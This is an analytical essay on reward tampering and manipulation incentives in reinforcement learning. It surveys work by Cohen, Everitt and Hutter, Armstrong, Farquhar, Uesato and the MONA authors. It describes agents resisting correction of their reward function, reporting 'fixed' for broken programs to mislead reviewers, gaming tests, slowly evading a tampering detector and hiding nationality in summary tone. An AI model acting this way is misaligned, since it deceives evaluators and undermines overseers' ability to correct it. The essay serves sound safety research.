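Suppose that in all past cases working programs received 0.9 and broken ones 0.1. Both hypotheses predict this record perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the record's probabilities under each hypothesis. That ratio is 1, so the agent's odds don't change, however long the record becomes.

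The agent could try to separate the hypotheses by writing "fixed" about a broken program. The world hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.1, and the signal hypothesis predicts 0.9. The reviewer believes the report and gives a rating of 0.9, so the simple form of the world hypothesis is wrong. The signal hypothesis can't fail a test of this kind, because the signal is the only reward the agent observes.

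Audits don't change this. If the reviewer's employer audits some of the programs and corrects the ratings, deception succeeds less often, which is valuable. But the corrected rating is still a signal, and the hypothesis that the agent should secure high ratings after any audit fits the new data just as well.

A less extreme hypothesis than the one about the signal is that the reward depends on the reviewer's belief. The experiment with the false report can't distinguish the two, because the belief and the rating rise together. Only a case where the agent changed the recorded rating without changing the reviewer's mind would distinguish them. An agent that learns to please the reviewer and one that learns to alter the record may therefore behave alike until they can alter it.

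A designer might reply that the agent should treat the misleading 0.9 as a faulty measurement and continue to believe that working programs are what matters. This view is coherent, and the observation doesn't refute it either. But the agent can't get it from the rewards alone. It would need to start with the idea that rewards are fallible evidence about something else, and with some opinion about when they go wrong.

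An agent facing this ambiguity will tamper with its reward only if several other conditions hold. It must consider the signal hypothesis and not begin with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. It must plan ahead and find it worthwhile to test which hypothesis is right. It also needs actions that reach the signal, and enough skill to overcome the people who would try to stop it. Cohen and colleagues are more guarded in another version of their abstract, which makes the argument depend on "a few assumptions" and says that the agent "may hypothesize" that the reward itself was what pleased people. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers based on the paper, goes much further and concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with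 human survival. That conclusion relies heavily on the assumptions about planning and skill, which the Bayesian calculation does not support.

Critics have questioned whether trained systems resemble this idealised agent. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, discusses the objection that a trained system may not try to maximise reward. In common forms of reinforcement learning, the training procedure uses the reward to adjust the system's parameters. A system trained this way could learn a habit of fixing programs without forming any representation of the reward, and it would then have no hypotheses about the reward's source to compare.

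The interview also compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving descendants, but most people care about food, status or their families and not about the number of their descendants as such. If training works similarly, a system might pursue things that went along with reward in the past. This weakens the claim that an advanced agent must seek the reward signal, but the agent might still seek a reviewer's approval, since that also went along with reward.

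How the agent learns also matters. A system that improves only by trial and error may never discover tampering if clumsy attempts bring low rewards, because training will discourage them before they become skilful. A system that plans with a model of its environment could foresee the benefit of a skilful attempt without first making a clumsy one. The argument by Cohen and colleagues applies much better to a system that plans.

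Experiments can remove the identification problem when the action, or a later variable, divides into parts that work along separate paths. Knowing the functions also removes it. Otherwise, more data may narrow the answer to a range but might not settle it. A perfect trial with four groups measures the interaction exactly, but someone must still decide how to divide it between the world and persuasion. The agent cannot learn from more rewards of the same kind whether its goal lies in the world or in the signal. The goal it ends up pursuing depends on its initial assumptions and on how training shapes the agent.

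## The view that the reward process can be fenced off in the diagram

Designers can try to settle beforehand whether an agent's goal lies in the world or in the reward signal, by choosing an objective under which the agent gains nothing from interfering with the signal. Everitt and Hutter took this approach in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019; revised in 2021 with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna). They draw the reward process, which is everything that turns a state of the world into a reward, as separate variables in a causal influence diagram. Then they look for an objective under which no directed path runs from the agent's action through those variables to its utility. If there is no such path, the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the variables.

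Everitt and Hutter expect that isolating and encrypting the reward process would fail against a sufficiently capable agent, so they want an agent with no motive to tamper with it. Their blog post with Kumar on the same work, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, adds that with a clear design principle, people don't have to guess which agents are safe. Standard reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the source of reward is outside the agent's environment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out this assumption and compares the reward mechanism to a trainer handing fish to a bear, which could easily reach the trainer.

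### Tampering in a grid of rocks and diamonds

An agent games its reward when it exploits a flaw in the reward process as it stands, and tampers when it changes the process. Everitt and Hutter illustrate tampering with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. The reward at each step is

(value of a diamond × diamonds in the goal area) + (value of a rock × rocks in the goal area).

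The intended values are +1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock. Two squares of the grid store the values that the reward function actually uses, and standing on one of these squares flips its value between +1 and −1. Visiting the user restores both intended values. At the start, the stored values are wrong and favour rocks.

A standard agent maximises whatever reward it receives, so it sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 at every step, while the intended function would give 0. The diagram contains both the path the designers want (action → position of the stones → reward) and an unwanted one (action → reward function → reward).

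An agent can also tamper with the reward function's inputs instead of the function itself. In a variant of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Visiting a certain square adds a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal.

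Both kinds of tampering have counterparts in the repair example. Flattery that makes the reviewer more lenient changes how they turn a report into a rating, much like flipping the stored values. Reporting that a broken program is "fixed" gives the reviewer false information without changing their standards.

### Optimising the current reward function

One remedy is to change which reward function the agent plans with. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t and Θ_t the reward function in force at that time. At time k, a standard agent maximises the expected value of

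R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + …

so it gains from any action that makes the later reward functions more generous. An agent that optimises its current reward function maximises

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

The agent predicts the future states and scores them all with its current reward function, Θ_k. Its actions cannot change Θ_k, which was in place before it acted. Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 design for programs that can rewrite their own code.

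The user may still correct the reward function later, and from then on the agent will score the future differently. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. How the agent deals with a possible correction depends on whether its plans take it into account.

If they do, the agent's later self is in effect another agent with other aims. The agent's action can then affect reward through the path action → later reward function → later action → later state → reward, and the agent does best by keeping the reward function as it is. In the grid, this agent gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the squares that store the values. It has nothing to gain from inflating its reward, but it resists correction. Everitt and Hutter therefore claim only that preserving the reward function is the one instrumental goal the agent may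 have for it.

The agent can instead plan as if it would use the current reward function to choose all its later actions. Later reward functions then have no causal path to the rewards in its plan, so the agent has no reason to alter the function or to protect it. In the grid, it makes no effort to avoid the user, receives the correction, and gathers diamonds as intended. This design guarantees that influencing the reward function is not an instrumental goal. The agent may still change the function by accident, and it won't guard it against other accidents. It also plans for a future in which no correction ever comes, so it may start work that it will later have to undo.

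These guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- **Private:** the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions.
- **Uninformative:** it carries no news about how the world will develop.
- **State-based:** the reward for a given moment depends on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force at that moment.

The agent that plans for changes needs all three. The agent that ignores them needs only privacy and state-based rewards.

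*MONA* (2025) applies the same graphical criterion to a more recent design, in which the agent optimises one step at a time and part of its reward is an overseer's approval of that step. An ordinary agent has control incentives over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has them only over the current step's state and rewards. Because the approval is one of those rewards, the agent still has an incentive to please the overseer at the current step, though the design removes the incentive to win them over through a multi-step plan.

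### Learning a goal that the agent cannot influence

It is odd to say that an agent respects future corrections if it ignores them. Everitt and Hutter also consider agents that foresee corrections but cannot influence what they will learn from them.

In direct learning, the reward depends on the intended reward function, a hidden variable that the agent cannot affect. The user's words and actions are only evidence about that function, so the agent gains nothing by making the user say that rocks are valuable. The claim is that, under suitably adapted versions of the three assumptions, the agent's only instrumental goal for the user's data is to make it more informative. In the grid, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits them as soon as it can. It would disregard a source that it knew to be unreliable.

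The agent can tell the two apart only if it knows how the evidence relates to the intended function. By Bayes' rule, it needs the probability of each piece of data given the intended function, the state and its own action. It never observes the intended function, so it can't learn these probabilities from experience, and the designer has to supply them. Designers often model the user as approximately rational, but Everitt and Hutter note that this model doesn't cover data the agent has tampered with. In the repair example, suppose the designer assumes that the reviewer approves a program only when its real condition satisfies them. If the agent wins approval for a broken program with a false report, it will infer that the reviewer doesn't mind broken programs.

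Another way to put the goal beyond the agent's influence is to use the reward function that the agent would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with an envelope in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in the envelope within the next hour can write its own. If it is told instead to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it can still write in the envelope, but doing so won't change its goal. With this counterfactual design, nobody has to specify how evidence relates to the intended reward function, provided that the agent can learn the process that produces the user's corrections and that this process would be the same under the safe policy.

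Both designs leave the agent with an incentive to gather information, and gathering it can do harm. Everitt and Hutter mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences.

### Rigging a learning process

Armstrong and colleagues define more exactly what it means for an agent to steer its own learning. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment μ, and the agent's history h merely helps it work out which environment it is in:

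P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

A process is unriggable if the expected reward function, averaged over everything the agent might observe, is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold.

Their running example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose, treating the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and yields a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking only reveals what was already settled. If each parent independently says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability, the process is unriggable, because the choice of parent doesn't change the chance of hearing "banker". It is still influenceable, since that choice decides the career when the parents disagree. If the mother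 is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because the child can then get 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

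An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its reward function favours that side. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to receive the reward function for the other side instead. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for White or for Black, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

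Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same optimal behaviour. So swapping and losing is also the best move under some uninfluenceable process. Uninfluenceability prevents the agent from influencing what its goal is, but it doesn't ensure that the goal is the right one.

They tested the career example in a small grid, where each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the father stands closer than the mother. A standard agent learned by asking either parent. A counterfactual agent used the answer it would have received under a safe policy of walking to the mother. The experiment treated the mother's answer as correct.

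| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

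When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids them because an answer would remove its chance of counting the money as a success. The last row depends more on the experimenters' choices, because nothing in the grid makes the mother right and the father wrong. If the safe policy had led to the father, his answer would have been correct, and the standard agent would have done well by asking him.

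### Rewarding the agent's beliefs

Even if the reward function is fixed, the agent can still tamper with its inputs. Everitt and Hutter consider Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that covers its lens with pictures of diamonds knows they are pictures, so its beliefs remain a better guide to the world than what it sees. An agent rewarded this way has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model if the reward function is fixed, the model is private, and the agent plans as if the model will never change.

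This solves the fake-diamond problem only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going. A reviewer would have to rate the agent's estimate of whether the program works, not the word "fixed". Friedl and colleagues' work on latent knowledge is about the difficulty of reading that estimate reliably. A reward function could instead check the agent's entire history and reward the agent only for following one approved policy, but a designer who can write down that policy may as well run it directly.

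### When the reward function is a person

The assumptions behind these guarantees are plausible for a file on a computer but fit a human evaluator badly. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that many situations may not fully satisfy the assumptions.

To begin with, a reviewer's opinion is not private. A reviewer who trusts the repair puts the program into use, and one who doubts it restores the old version. This creates a path that has nothing to do with the rating:

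action → reviewer's belief → decision to use the program → state of the world → reward.

An agent that wants exactly what its designers want, a repaired program in use, and scores the future with its current reward function still has an incentive to influence what the reviewer believes. Falsely assuring the reviewer can serve its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that an agent has an incentive to modify human enforcement that stands between it and its goal. The paper calls this incentive formally derived, although a path in the diagram shows only that such an incentive is possible.

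People also reveal information. An angry rating may be the agent's only clue that the program crashed on the reviewer's machine. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent planning for changes to its reward function may interfere with the reward function to learn from the user's reaction. An agent that ignores such changes doesn't have this incentive if it also assumes that it will never see the later reward function.

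The most serious mismatch is that people change their minds. Everitt and Hutter say they consider only a fixed intended task, so their diagrams have no arrow from the agent's action to the intended reward function. If we add one to allow for an agent whose arguments can change what the user wants, the graphical criterion gives different results for some of the designs.

| Design | Possible incentive if the user's aims are fixed | Possible incentive if the agent can change them |
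|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, planning for changes | Preserve the reward function | Also keep the user from changing their mind |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | None | None |
| Direct learning | Make the user's data more informative | Also move the user's aims towards something easier |
| Counterfactual reward function | Learn what the safe policy would have led to | The same, but the agent must also predict how the user's mind would have developed |

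Direct learning performs worst, because its reward depends on the variable that the agent can now change. Suppose a father wants his child to be a doctor, and an agent meant to serve his wishes talks him into preferring banking. The agent can now earn a reward of 10 instead of 1. The father sincerely prefers banking, and the agent has learned this correctly, without falsifying any evidence.

A designer could block this path by tying the reward to what the father wanted at the start. But the agent would then also disregard changes of mind he has good reason to make, such as one after learning that his child faints at the sight of blood. Models in which the reward function changes over time raise the same question of which version of a person should count.

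Developers could instead use a person's feedback only to train a new agent from scratch, so that the agent that changed the person's mind never receives the resulting reward. But then an agent could no longer ask the person questions and learn from the answers as it works.

Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers have to specify a great deal rigorously in advance, such as what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent" in the career example.

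### Who decides what counts as tampering

Everitt and Hutter write that reward function tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". A Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of a reinforcement learning problem, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Their definition of tampering also requires someone to identify a part of the environment as the reward function and to state the conditions under which it is supposed to operate. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not step on the squares that store the values.

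Without these labels, the grid is a puzzle in which flipping two switches raises the score, and an agent that flips them has solved it. The arrows and functions are the same with or without the labels. Identifying input tampering requires a similar judgment, because it means changing how the facts relate to the input beyond an intended range. For example, an agent may turn its head, which changes what its camera shows, but may not hold a picture in front of the lens.

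Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, makes the same point about wireheading, an older name for seizing control of one's own reward. A person is testing an AI and presses a button if it seems to behave well. The AI tricks them into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading. Now suppose the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave. The same software playing the same trick is now doing what its developers wanted. Armstrong's later post, *Defining AI wireheading*, defines the term more tightly, as taking control of a measuring system instead of optimising the property the system measures. Whether an action fits that definition still depends on whether the true goal was the property or the measurement.

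So the approach does rely on a normative assumption about which variables deserve protection. The diagram can't determine that, though it can show that a given objective creates no incentive on a given variable.

Defenders can reply that designers are entitled to state their intentions. A bank decides who may open its vault, but whether someone has burgled it is still a matter of fact. Also, if an agent optimises its current reward function and ignores later changes, the designers have to identify that function, but they needn't list all the ways of corrupting it. If the assumptions hold, the agent has no incentive to influence the function in any way, including ways nobody has thought of.

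This is a good reply when the reward function is a file that the designers own. When the evaluator is human, removing every incentive to influence their beliefs also removes a truthful agent's incentive to inform them. Designers who want to keep that incentive while discouraging lies must choose which influences to allow. They can do this by selecting causal paths, as path-specific objectives do, or by stating the intended conditions for the evaluator. The natural condition would be that the agent does not mislead the evaluator, but this already relies on the distinction between informing and misleading that the diagram was supposed to provide.

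The designers' intentions may also be the wrong standard for tampering. Designers can decide what a stored number is for, but they have less authority over another person's judgment. In Armstrong's example, the AI manipulated the inspector, but everything went as the developers intended, so by their standard it was not tampering.

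## Training an agent to ignore effects that pass through the evaluator

A path-specific objective rewards an agent only for effects that travel along permitted arrows in a causal diagram. Designers can use one to try to allow some influences on the evaluator and discourage others. The agent can still affect the world in other ways, but it gets no reward for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues proposed this approach in 2022, and it is the most developed version of the view that causal structure is enough to keep an agent from manipulating people.

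This approach doesn't require anyone to specify which beliefs or preferences a person ought to have. The designer of a recommender system would find it hard to rank its users' political opinions, and many users would object to the attempt. Farquhar and colleagues would rather give the agent no reason to change those opinions than a reason to push people towards the "right" ones.

### Delicate state

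Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if a reward for it is hard to specify, and manipulable if deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are a likely example.

A variable can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no acceptable ranking of its values, or designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. The law may forbid rewarding an agent for changing the variable, as it might if an agent earned money for moving a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as a judge is supposed to apply the law without considering the political consequences. A reward may also be unenforceable, because if an agent can rewrite its reward function, the new function may not punish it for doing so.

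The reviewer's belief in the repair example is subtle for this last reason. The best belief is easy to define, since it is the one that matches the condition of the program. But the reviewer bases the rating on that same belief, so a reviewer who believes a false report won't mark the agent down for it.

Removing an agent's incentive to influence a delicate part of the world is only safe if that part is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives fumbling, or even being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. Nobody has a general way to prove that something is stable, though a single example can show that it isn't.

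### The objective

Suppose the agent is considering an action a, and let ā be some default action. Let Z_a be the delicate state that would follow from a, and Z_ā the one that would follow from ā. An ordinary agent chooses a to maximise

E[U(a, Z_a)],

while an agent with a path-specific objective maximises

E[U(a, Z_ā)].

To calculate the second quantity, the designer first simulates how the delicate state would develop after the default action. The designer then simulates the action under consideration, but sets the delicate state at each later step to its value from the first simulation. Everything else responds to the action as usual. The designer assumes a policy for the agent's future choices.

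In the causal diagram, this removes every directed path from the action to the later delicate state, including indirect paths through other parts of the world. The graphical criterion therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive.

The deletion happens only in the model the designer uses to calculate the reward. In the real environment, the agent's actions still reach the delicate state and may change it systematically as a side effect. Designers usually need a simulation to calculate the reward because it depends on effects that experiments generally can't identify over more than one step.

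Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate Z_ā. For a news recommender with the user's interests as the delicate state, they would work as follows:

- **Policy baseline:** simulate how the user's interests would develop under a recommender that the designer trusts.
- **State baseline:** apply a rule for how people's interests usually change, without simulating any recommender.
- **Fixed state:** assume that the user's interests stay as they are now.

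The policy baseline is the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. The fixed state requires only a record of the present, and works well if little would have changed anyway. Whichever method the designer uses, the estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive comes back. If the designer uses the delicate state that the agent's behaviour produces, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

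Some of the designs in the previous section are special cases of this approach. Optimising the current reward function treats the reward function as the delicate part and uses a fixed state for it. The counterfactual reward function uses a policy baseline.

### Two simulations

In the first test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can get past only by barging them into the river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed where they are. Farquhar and colleagues also scored each agent with a penalty of 11 for barging that was hidden from the agents.

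| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward with the penalty counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long way, but takes the short way after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last row shows that the agent doesn't ignore the delicate state itself. If it knocks the person into the river by accident, it sees that the short way is open and takes it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this the right behaviour in many cases, though one might prefer an agent that helped the person out of the water. The objective gives it no reason to help either.

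The second test, based on earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users are more likely to click on articles that interest them, and clicking makes them more loyal. They also become more interested in whatever topics the recommender shows them. Several recommenders learn in parallel, and copies of the most successful ones periodically replace the least successful. This selection favours recommenders that make their users' tastes more predictable.

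Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since earning loyalty through good service seemed acceptable. They changed the score that determines which recommenders survive, using each of the three baselines in turn. Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences compared with the unmodified system, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. The recommendations remained about as accurate as before, and loyalty changed just as much.

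However, even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulation assumes that people come to like what they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift by showing people the same topics repeatedly, even if it has no incentive to change their preferences. The preferences in this simulation are therefore not stable, so removing the incentive wasn't enough to protect them. Ward and colleagues likewise note that path-specific objectives don't help with echo chambers, where a person's interests and the recommendations reinforce each other.

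It is also hard to say how much better the slower drift is. Farquhar and colleagues could penalise barging because everyone agrees that pushing people into rivers is bad, but they had no corresponding score for the recommender. They write that they don't really understand how it would be desirable to behave towards users' preferences.

### Freezing the report in the repair example

In both simulations, the agent can earn a reward without using the delicate state, either by walking the long way round or by recommending an article that the user already likes. An agent that depends on a reviewer's rating has no such alternative, because everything it does affects the rating through the reviewer's belief. If the designer treats the whole belief as delicate and sets it to what careless, truthful work would have produced, every action earns 0.50.

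A more selective designer could block only the direct arrow from action to report and leave the path repair → report → belief intact. The agent would then get the expected rating its work would have received if the report had followed some default rule, regardless of what the agent actually writes.

| Default reporting rule | Credit for careful work | Credit for careless work | Gain from care |
|---|---|---|---|
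| Truthful | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Always favourable | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Silence, with a constant rating of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

All three defaults block the same arrow and remove the incentive to lie, but only the truthful default gives the agent a reason to repair the program. When the default is silence, the reward contains no information about the work.

The diagram doesn't determine which of these rules to use. If the default is what would have happened without the agent, silence is the natural choice, since nobody else was going to write a report. A designer who instead takes the agent's existing habits as the default may end up with the second row. To get the first row, the designer has to choose truthful reporting as the standard, which is a normative assumption. Even if the designer's reason is practical rather than ethical, namely that the truthful default makes the reward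 vary with the quality of the work, it depends on what the designer wants the reward to do, and that isn't in the diagram.

The truthful default is also difficult to apply. To credit an agent for a particular repair, the designer has to know what a truthful report on it would have been, and therefore whether the program works. A designer who knew that could tell the reviewer directly. The designer could instead train the agent on programs with thorough tests and hope its careful habits carry over to programs nobody can test. This might work, but the causal analysis doesn't show that it will.

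The agent's credit doesn't depend on its actual report, so an agent that works carefully gets 0.82 whether it reports truthfully or always writes "fixed". It has no incentive to prefer either, so its reports will depend on habits from other training or on chance. If the reviewer takes every report at face value, even a "fixed" that the agent had no incentive to write will mislead them about a broken program. This means the reviewer's belief is not stable in the sense the method requires.

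Good explanations lose their reward too. Suppose the agent can demonstrate the program to the reviewer, who then gives a rating of 0.99 if it works and 0.01 if it doesn't. With careful work, the demonstration earns an expected rating of

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892.

If the default is a plain truthful report, the agent is credited with only 0.82. An agent that works carefully and always writes "fixed" is also credited with 0.82, though it would actually earn 0.90. So the objective removes both the 0.072 that an agent could gain by explaining its work well and the 0.08 that it could gain by slanting its report. The agent then has no reason to give a demonstration if doing so takes any effort.

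The designer could draw the demonstration as a separate variable and allow its effect on the reviewer while still blocking the effect of the report's wording. That would restore the reward for explaining well, but someone would first have to decide that demonstrations are a legitimate way to win a reviewer's confidence. Farquhar and colleagues list this kind of difficulty among their limitations, calling the choice of what is delicate "a complicated ethical decision". They add that it can be hard to draw the right causal graph for a real setting and to observe psychological states such as beliefs.

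### Penalising influence instead

Impact penalties are another way to discourage manipulation. The designer compares the person's beliefs or preferences after the agent's action with what they would have been after a default action, and penalizes the agent for the difference. According to Ward and colleagues, an impact penalty makes the agent try to avoid influencing the person, whereas a path-specific objective only keeps it from trying to influence them.

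Impact penalties and path-specific objectives create different incentives when a user's preferences would change anyway. Ward and colleagues point out that an agent with an impact penalty still has an incentive to control those preferences, because it gains by keeping them close to the baseline. If a user is about to develop a new interest that the baseline doesn't include, the agent may try to prevent it. An agent with a path-specific objective gains nothing from encouraging or preventing the interest.

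In the repair example, an impact penalty doesn't distinguish honest from dishonest influence. If the default is silence, with a belief of 0.5, and the penalty is half the change the agent makes to that belief, then a plain report that moves the belief by 0.4 up or down has a penalty of 0.2, whether it is true or false. A demonstration moves the belief by 0.49, so its penalty is 0.245.

| Behaviour, with careful work | Expected rating | After the penalty |
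|---|---|---|
| Truthful report | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Always "fixed" | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Demonstration | 0.892 | 0.647 |
| Silence | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Always writing "fixed" still beats truthful reporting by 0.08, and its lead over the demonstration has grown. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because true and false reports are penalized equally however high it is. A high enough penalty makes silence the best choice. The largest penalty falls on the demonstration, which gives the reviewer the most accurate belief.

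If the default were truthful reporting instead, the penalty would apply to lies. But the designer would then need to know the truth about each program, as with a path-specific objective, and the penalty would still apply to a demonstration that improved on the plain report.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed a method that avoids some of these calculations. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first and asks a supervisor how much they approve of the second, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely depending on the answer. If the agent carries out an action that corrupts the feedback, the corrupted feedback usually applies to a different action.

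For example, suppose the supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. An agent that gets feedback on the action it has just taken receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent draws the action it takes separately from the action it gets feedback on, and currently tampers half the time. Tampering then adds 5 on average to the feedback on either action, so working averages 6 and tampering averages 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

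The general argument is short. Let δ(k) be the true approval of the query k, let c be the amount added by corruption, and let π(k) be the probability that the policy chooses k. The average update to the policy is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The last term splits into a product because the query is independent of the action that caused the corruption. Its second factor is zero, since the policy's probabilities always sum to 1. On average, then, the update is the same as it would be without corruption.

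This proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to the feedback on every query. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of corruption don't meet this condition. Some condition is necessary, though, because no method could learn from feedback that an agent had overwritten with a constant.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between paired blocks stores the feedback, so an agent can alter it by moving the blocks. The researchers used two common training methods, policy gradients and Q-learning.

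| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Standard, with feedback that it cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

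The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% roughly indicates how often tampering happens by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate. The detector worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent that did train against it learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time.

Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling was added. Agents that received approval for the action they had just taken, and were optimized only for the current step, tampered far less than the standard agent. They altered the feedback when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't seek the blocks out. Uesato and colleagues warn that this effect probably depends on the task. The approval also came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the experiments don't show how a human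 supervisor would respond.

Farquhar and colleagues treat decoupled approval as a path-specific objective in which the delicate state is whatever produces the feedback, and the default comes from a separate draw from the agent's own policy. With a human evaluator, the method would work best against influences that affect every judgment equally. If flattery adds 0.05 to all of a reviewer's ratings, the increase cancels out. The effect of a false report of "fixed" remains, because it raises the reviewer's opinion of only that repair.

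The supervisor must also be able to judge an action before seeing its results. Uesato and colleagues assume that the supervisor knows the environment well enough to do this accurately. A reviewer who is told that a program is broken will presumably reject an agent's plan to write "fixed" about it, but a reviewer who isn't told needs to know whether the program is broken to judge the plan.

### Rewarding one step at a time

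*MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", 2025), the one-step design from the previous section, also relies on approval. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful a step will be later. The agent can therefore learn long-term plans, but only those that make sense to the overseer.

One of the paper's experiments resembles the repair example. A language model writes tests for a programming problem, then writes code that is scored on those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests the model hadn't seen. The MONA model got a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Both models were rewarded by the same rule at each step, but the MONA model gained nothing at the first step from making the second one easier.

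In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each application using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

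The result depended on how the researchers defined approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, they replaced the overseer's judgment of the summary with the outcome that a separate, fixed model reached after reading it. The MONA model then learned to pass on the nationality. The paper concludes that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when the agent carries it out. This prevents rigged outcomes from fooling the overseer, but the overseer can still approve a bad plan if it is persuasive.

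*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA with approval from a learned model. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent should push one block into a hole, but it can also block a camera and get credit for two. In the data released with *MONA*, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with perfect approval did so in none. Heath's best agent with learned approval didn't exploit the camera either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval.

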